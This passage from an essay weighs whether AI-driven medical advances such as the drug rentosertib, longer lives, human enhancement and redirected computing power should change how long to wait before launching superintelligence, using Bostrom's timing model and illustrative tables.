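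After that, rentosertib had to go through the same tests as any other drug. The company ran two placebo-controlled trials, an early one with 78 healthy volunteers and then the one with 71 patients. The next trial will follow 320 patients for a year, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), and the first patient took the drug in September 2026. Xu expects approval three to four years after the start of this trial, in 2029 or 2030, if all goes well. So this last stage alone should take longer than all the time AI saved.

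The next table uses invented numbers to show how the stages limit one another. "Rollout" includes building factories and getting the drug to most of the people who need it.

| Change | Discovery | Trials and approval | Rollout | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3 years | 8 years | 3 years | 14 years |
| AI speeds up discovery threefold | 1 year | 8 years | 3 years | 12 years |
| AI makes discovery instant | 0 years | 8 years | 3 years | 11 years |
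| Faster discovery, and trials take half as long | 1 year | 4 years | 3 years | 8 years |

Even instant discovery would cut the total by only about a fifth. AI could help more by choosing better drugs. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. If hospitals can test 100 drugs a year and ten succeed, doubling the success rate produces ten more medicines a year without extra patients or doctors. Faster discovery alone would add none, because the hospitals are already testing as many drugs as they can.

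Trials can go much faster in an emergency. In January 2020, Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and regulators authorised it that December. Testing and manufacturing still took nearly all of the eleven months in between, even though governments paid for factories before anyone knew the vaccine worked. By the end of 2021, only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid vaccine.

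Manufacturing can be a bottleneck in rich countries too. American regulators approved the weight-loss drug Wegovy in June 2021, but factories could not make enough to meet demand, and the shortage lasted from 2022 until early 2025. A treatment for ageing would have far more potential customers.

It would also be unusually slow to test. A trial needs about 630 deaths to have a good chance of detecting a drug that cuts the death rate by a fifth. If 2 percent of untreated participants die each year, a trial with 10,000 people would reach that number in about three and a half years, but one with 2,000 people would need about twenty. Enrolling more people can therefore shorten a trial up to a point, but a shorter trial can't reveal a harm that appears only after a decade of treatment.

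Ageing clocks might shorten these trials. They estimate a person's biological age from measurements such as blood protein levels, so researchers could see a drug's effect without waiting to compare death rates. Insilico Medicine says patients' biological age fell on six such clocks after they took rentosertib. But a drug might change a clock's reading without lengthening life, and researchers need long trials to find out whether patients live longer.

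### Amodei's forecast

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists, by which he meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The forecast therefore gives limited support to the idea that weaker, specialised systems would be enough.

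Two years later, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote in Townhall that Americans were entitled to ask which diseases AI had cured. So far, it's hard to name one. Insilico Medicine acknowledged in 2025 that no drug from AI-powered discovery had made it through clinical testing. Zasocitinib may become the first, if one counts a drug that AI helped design for a known target. But in September 2026 Amodei still expected cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

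For his forecast to be right, the whole of biology would have to go about ten times as fast. By the company's own figures, AI has made the search for a candidate drug two to four times as fast. Putting ten times as many drugs through trials at once would produce ten times as many cures each year after the first group had finished. But the first patients would still wait as long as before, and the trials would need many more volunteers, nurses and laboratories.

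Amodei anticipated part of this objection, arguing that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so it takes many patients to see any benefit. Zasocitinib supports his argument, because its effect is so large that a few dozen patients would have been enough to show it beats a placebo. But regulators also want to know about rare harms. However well a drug works, a company has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000.

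The same limits could apply to cures from a superintelligence. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because their medicines would need long trials and then years to reach most of the world. But in his model, the death rate drops as soon as a superintelligence launches successfully. If its treatments also took ten years to arrive, the frail 85-year-old in the earlier example would have an 80 percent chance of seeing a safe launch today, but only a 20 percent chance of living long enough to benefit. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could test treatments without long trials, or whether people would trust the results.

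### How better medicine changes the case for haste

A year's delay does less harm if fewer people die each year. Slowing ageing would help most, because cancer, heart disease, dementia and many infections become more dangerous with age. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, so a treatment that made everyone biologically eight years younger would roughly halve the death rate. Ending all cancer deaths would do much less, because cancer causes only about a fifth of American deaths. Thayer puts the number at roughly 600,000 a year.

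The next table applies Bostrom's waiting rule to several death rates, with a launch risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. These calculations are illustrative, and Bostrom did not publish them.

| Death rate before launch | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Average person's chance of living to see a safe launch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As Bostrom assumes | 9.4 years | 18.6% | 64% |
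| A fifth lower | 11.2 years | 15.4% | 68% |
| Half as high | 15.3 years | 10.0% | 74% |
| Nine-tenths lower | 32.3 years | 1.7% | 91% |

Better medicine helps existing people in two ways in this model. Fewer of them die each year, and they can wait longer for a safer launch. It also reduces the disagreement between people who care only about those alive today and people who care most about humanity's survival. If the death rate is 90 percent lower, the best wait for living people is about 32 years, close to the 38 years that is best for humanity's survival when the background risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year.

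The table assumes that the death rate falls at once, but a later treatment could still change the decision. Suppose everyone knew that a treatment would halve the death rate in a certain year. If it arrived within about 12 years, waiting for it and launching after 15.3 years would be better than launching after 9.4 years. That deadline would be hard to meet for a drug that has not yet entered trials. But people wouldn't have to decide now whether to wait for the drug. They could wait nine years, which is optimal in the model even without the treatment, and then see how close it was.

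Bostrom similarly argues that if people became confident that medicine would reduce age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to postpone the launch of superintelligence by 50 years. The risk of dying during that delay would be about the same as the risk of dying within less than ten years today.

He also tests an extreme case, in which the death rate falls to its post-launch level as soon as developers have a system they could launch. In his basic formula, people would then have no reason to launch, because they would already have the long lives that a launch offers. But when he discounts later years by 3 percent and allows for better lives after the launch, the best pauses get longer, though not dramatically, because most of the gains in safety come early in the pause and because impatience now matters more than mortality.

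In a simpler version, without risk aversion or the early burst of safety progress, the effect of fewer deaths depends heavily on impatience. Suppose life is twice as good after a launch, and the risk again starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth a year. The drop in deaths then lengthens the best wait from 6.7 to 14.1 years at a discount rate of 3 percent, and from 7.7 to 19.4 years at 1.5 percent. Bostrom's tables show the same pattern, with much longer waits at the lower discount rate, especially when the starting risk is very high. Long life therefore removes only part of the case for haste, because people who expect superintelligence to make life much better will still want it fairly soon.

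One commenter complained that Bostrom treats life extension without superintelligence as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because the paper begins with the number of people who die each day. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would make it better to wait longer, but that technical progress had been slow and expensive treatments might not reach enough people. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence could speed up this progress, and took that as another reason to pause late rather than early.

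The exchange also covered cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. It could let some people wait for the benefits, though it delivers none itself. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them. If half of all people did, and it worked for half of those, a quarter of the people who died before the launch could still benefit from it. The best wait in the basic model would then grow from 9.4 to nearly 12 years.

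### Whether longer lives would make AI builders patient

Some people hope that longevity research would also make AI companies more cautious. They suspect that many AI builders are in a hurry because they expect to die within a few decades. Such a person would lose only those decades in a catastrophe, but might gain centuries if superintelligence went well. If medicine offered a long life without superintelligence, the same person would have much more to lose and less to gain by gambling on it.

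The strength of this effect would depend on whether the builder can choose when to launch. In Bostrom's comparison of launching now or never, raising life expectancy without superintelligence from 40 to 80 years lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97 to 94 percent. If the builder can choose the date, halving the death rate lowers the risk at which it makes sense to launch from 18.6 to 10 percent. Longer lives would therefore give a selfish builder a good reason to delay the launch but hardly any reason to cancel it.

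We don't know how many people build AI in the hope of extending their own lives. People also work on it for money, status, curiosity or the wish to help others, and few would admit to a reporter that they were risking everyone's lives to extend their own. Even if they do fear death, a company that hurries because it might lose to a rival would still have that reason to hurry if its staff expected to live to 150.

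Medical success could increase the demand for AI. If an AI-designed drug slowed ageing, many people would conclude that a more capable AI could do better, and investors would probably agree. *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a forum post about his paper, predicts that promising medical results from AI could start a wider public debate about rushing to superintelligence. It adds that many Western politicians are old and would have an extra incentive to rush. A treatment developed without AI would do less to increase this demand.

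Longevity research might also take talented people away from alignment. Recruiting biologists would take few people from alignment, since most of them were never going to work on AI. The loss would be greater if machine-learning researchers left alignment to design drugs, though those who left capabilities work to do so would make the world safer. Longer careers would keep experienced people in both alignment and capabilities research, but more of them in capabilities, which is a much bigger field.

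Longevity research is still worth doing for its benefits to patients alone. By preventing deaths, it also reduces the harm of waiting for superintelligence, even if no AI builder changes their mind. But a funder whose main goal is safer AI in the next ten years would do better to pay for alignment research directly.

### Smarter people before smarter machines

Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, despite their call for a ban. Bostrom notes that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" to help the world through the transition. Several commenters on his paper also preferred to improve human intelligence first. One argued that smarter people would solve alignment, extend lifespans and improve the quality of life, which would be much better than building an unaligned superintelligence now.

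Enhancing researchers' abilities might help with the part of alignment that more money can't speed up. A step that takes one person 25 years in Soares's toy model might take a much more able person ten years. Enhanced researchers could also speed up ordinary medicine, or AI capabilities, if they worked on those instead.

The main problem with editing embryos for much higher intelligence is time. Even if scientists knew how to do it, and they don't, the child would need about 25 years to become a researcher, far longer than the 9.4-year wait in Bostrom's basic example. Most countries also forbid edited pregnancies, and a mistake would harm a child who never agreed to the experiment and who might pass the harm on to their own children. Drugs or brain implants for adults would be faster, but nobody has shown that either can turn an ordinary scientist into an exceptional one.

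Whether enhancement is worth the wait depends on how much progress ordinary researchers make in the meantime. Suppose launch risk is 50 percent today and the first enhanced researchers start work in 30 years. If ordinary research cuts the remaining risk by 5 percent a year, it will be down to about 11 percent by then, and enhanced researchers will have less risk left to remove. If ordinary research cuts it by only 1 percent a year, the risk will still be 37 percent. Ten years in which enhanced researchers cut it by 10 percent a year would then bring it down to about 13 percent. The plan therefore makes more sense for people who, like Yudkowsky and Soares, think today's researchers are making little progress. It also requires a ban that lasts for decades, and many of the people alive at the start would die before it ended.

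### Using the same chips to fight disease

In November 2026, Thayer proposed that AI companies stop racing to build systems that improve themselves and start curing diseases. He wants each leading developer to promise at least 75 percent of its computing power to serving businesses, researchers and ordinary Americans. He cites an estimate that they now use less than 40 percent for this. He also wants the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science, to concentrate on curing cancer before the end of President Trump's term. Several developers have committed $2.4 billion in computing power to the programme.

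Most of the chips used to train new models could also run existing ones, so a data centre that trains a model this month can run an existing one for hospitals next month. Some of the benefits would come quickly. People already ask chatbots for medical advice, and better advice could help patients notice a serious symptom or take their medicines properly. Worldwide, only about one in five adults with high blood pressure has it under control, although cheap pills for it have existed for decades. A chatbot can remind people to take the pills but can't supply them, so existing models would help most where clinics and medicines are already available.

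The staff are harder to move. An engineer who trains language models can help build a model of proteins, but can't recruit cancer patients or run a ward. Thayer thinks the bottleneck in biomedical discovery may now be computation rather than ideas. That may be true of discovery, but testing a drug takes years. In September 2026, rentosertib was already in the last trial planned before approval, and it probably won't be on sale before Trump's term ends in January 2029. A cancer drug that AI designs in 2027 has almost no chance of being on sale by then. Money for trials and factories might save more lives than the same amount spent on chips.

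The 75 percent rule also doesn't specify what the companies would use the computing power for. They could meet the target by selling more coding assistants and video generators, without helping any patients. Some of the researchers they served might be building rival AI systems. Models good at designing medicines could also help someone design a biological weapon, so wider access would need safeguards.

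The rule could still slow the race. If a company now uses 60 percent of its compute for capabilities research and had to cut that to 25 percent, the research would continue at about 65 percent of its current pace, assuming as Gan does that pace rises with the square root of compute. Alignment researchers would have more time before the next models arrive, while patients would get more help from existing ones.

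But alignment research would have to share the remaining 25 percent with capabilities research. A company under pressure from its rivals might cut safety work first, which would make the extra time less useful. Thayer's proposal could avoid this by counting alignment research towards the 75 percent. The outside evaluators who checked compliance would then have to make sure companies didn't relabel capabilities research as safety work.
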